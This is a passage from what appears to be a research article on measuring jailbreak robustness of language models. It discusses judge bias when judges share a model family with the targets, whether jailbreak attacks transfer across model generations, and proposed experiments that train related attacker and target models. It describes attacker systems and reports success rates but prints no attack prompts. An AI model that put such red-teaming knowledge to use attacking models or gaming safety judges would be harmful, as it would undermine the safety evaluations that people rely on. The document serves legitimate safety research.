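Using a judge from the same model family as the target can also affect the score, and again the direction is uncertain. A judge with the same training as the target may apply the same standard of what is acceptable and miss harmful replies, which would make the target look safer. It may also rate the target's writing as especially clear and convincing, which would make the target look more vulnerable on a scale that reserves the top score for detailed, usable guidance.

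Hagendorff and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 as two of their three judges, so the Gemini and Grok targets were partly judging their own replies. One judge's bias affects the average harm score less than it affects whether a reply counts as a maximum. If one judge scores a reply a point too low, the average falls by only a third of a point. But if a reply counts as a maximum only when the three scores average 5, every judge has to give it a 5, so one lenient judge can keep a jailbreak from counting even when the other two give it the top score. The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs don't have this problem, because neither developer had a model on the panel.

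This kind of bias need not distort the two-by-two estimate. The judges read the target's replies, and if they favour Gemini's, they should do so whether the attacker was Gemini or DeepSeek-R1. The bias then has the same effect as extra resistance in the Gemini target, and it cancels out of the estimate along with the target's actual resistance. The bias cancels only if the same judges score all four cells.

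The formula fails when each attacker also judges its own attack. In the Qwen and Llama example, a Qwen judge would score the Qwen attacker's results and a Llama judge the Llama attacker's. The judge would be related to the target exactly when the attacker was, so the judges' bias would show up as a family effect of the attackers. The separate final judge in the grid study mostly prevents this for ASR@25, but not for ASR@1, which also depends on the attacker's own scores.

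A related judge doesn't always seem to make much difference. When Young replaced WildGuard with a judge unrelated to the OLMo models, the gap in refusals between the newer and older OLMo models changed by less than five points, and some other difference between the two judges could explain even that change. But the judges in that test only had to recognise refusals, which is easier than deciding how harmful an answer is and leaves less room for bias.

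### Transfer between generations

An attacker trained on one model might keep its advantage against the developer's next version. Whether it does is a separate question from whether two current models have similar weaknesses, because the developer has had time to fix the earlier model's weaknesses.

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer within a model family. In tests by Feng and colleagues, ADV-LLM, which was trained against Llama-3-8B, broke Llama-3.1-8B on every request, though the two models are only one minor release apart. Jailbreak-R1 did slightly worse against Llama-3-8B after extra training against Llama-2-7B. The drop could be chance, but it isn't evidence of transfer within the family. Panfilov and colleagues also say that attackers trained on one target often transfer poorly to newer ones.

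GPT-Red's stored attacks also worked less well on OpenAI's later GPT-5 models than on earlier ones. Other changes to the later models may have blocked the attacks by accident, or OpenAI may have trained the models on similar attacks. If it did, the attacks became less effective because the attacker and targets shared a developer, which could use the attacks to improve its defenses. A model from a company that had never seen the attacks might be easier to break.

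Models with a common ancestor don't necessarily have the same weaknesses either. Vicuna was fine-tuned from Llama 2, so the two have more in common than many models that share a brand name. Yet when Vicuna was the attacker in PAIR and TAP, it jailbroke Vicuna almost every time and Llama 2 hardly ever. Meta's safety training probably explains much of the difference. For jailbreaks, it may matter more whether two models learned to refuse from the same examples than whether they started from the same weights.

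Resistance can also vary a good deal between models from the same developer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which reports the same experiments as Franco's paper, combines results from the two kinds of attack that all three Anthropic models faced, giving success rates of 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker, but the other two models faced the same one and their rates still differ by a factor of about two. An evaluator estimating a family effect therefore needs a separate resistance term for each target and can't use one Claude model as a stand-in for another.

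The two-by-two method can also test transfer. An evaluator would collect prompts that worked on an older Llama model and prompts that worked on an older Qwen model, then send both sets to a newer model from each line. If each set worked unusually well on the newer model from its own line, after allowing for differences in prompt strength and target resistance, weaknesses would be passing from one generation to the next. Because the prompts are already written, the attacker also can't refuse during the test.

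### Making relatives on purpose

Direct tests of how a shared model family affects measured robustness are hard to find, and none of the studies discussed here isolates the effect. They include same-family pairs because those models were available, not to vary the relationship while holding everything else constant.

A good start would be a two-by-two design that tests attackers from two existing model families against targets from the same two families. It would use attackers of equal strength, a third attacker from outside both families, judges from yet another developer, and several hundred requests. But existing families differ in many ways at once, so the result wouldn't show which part of the shared training mattered.

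Researchers could test for a family effect by making related models themselves. They could take two open-weight base models of similar ability, neither with safety training, and make an attacker and a target from each. Both attackers would get the same training in writing attacks, and both targets would get the same safety training, so related pairs would differ from unrelated pairs only in sharing a base model. If the related pairs still had higher success rates than the formula predicts without a family effect, the shared base model would be the likely cause.

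The opposite experiment would start all the models from one base and vary the safety training. The researchers would write two sets of refusal examples, train one target on each, and train each attacker on one of the same two sets before its attack training. An attacker and target trained on the same set would count as related. Repeating both experiments with new base models and new refusal examples would show whether the effect was general or specific to the models used. Small models would be enough to begin with, because the experiments test whether being related to the target has any measurable effect when the attackers are equally skilled.
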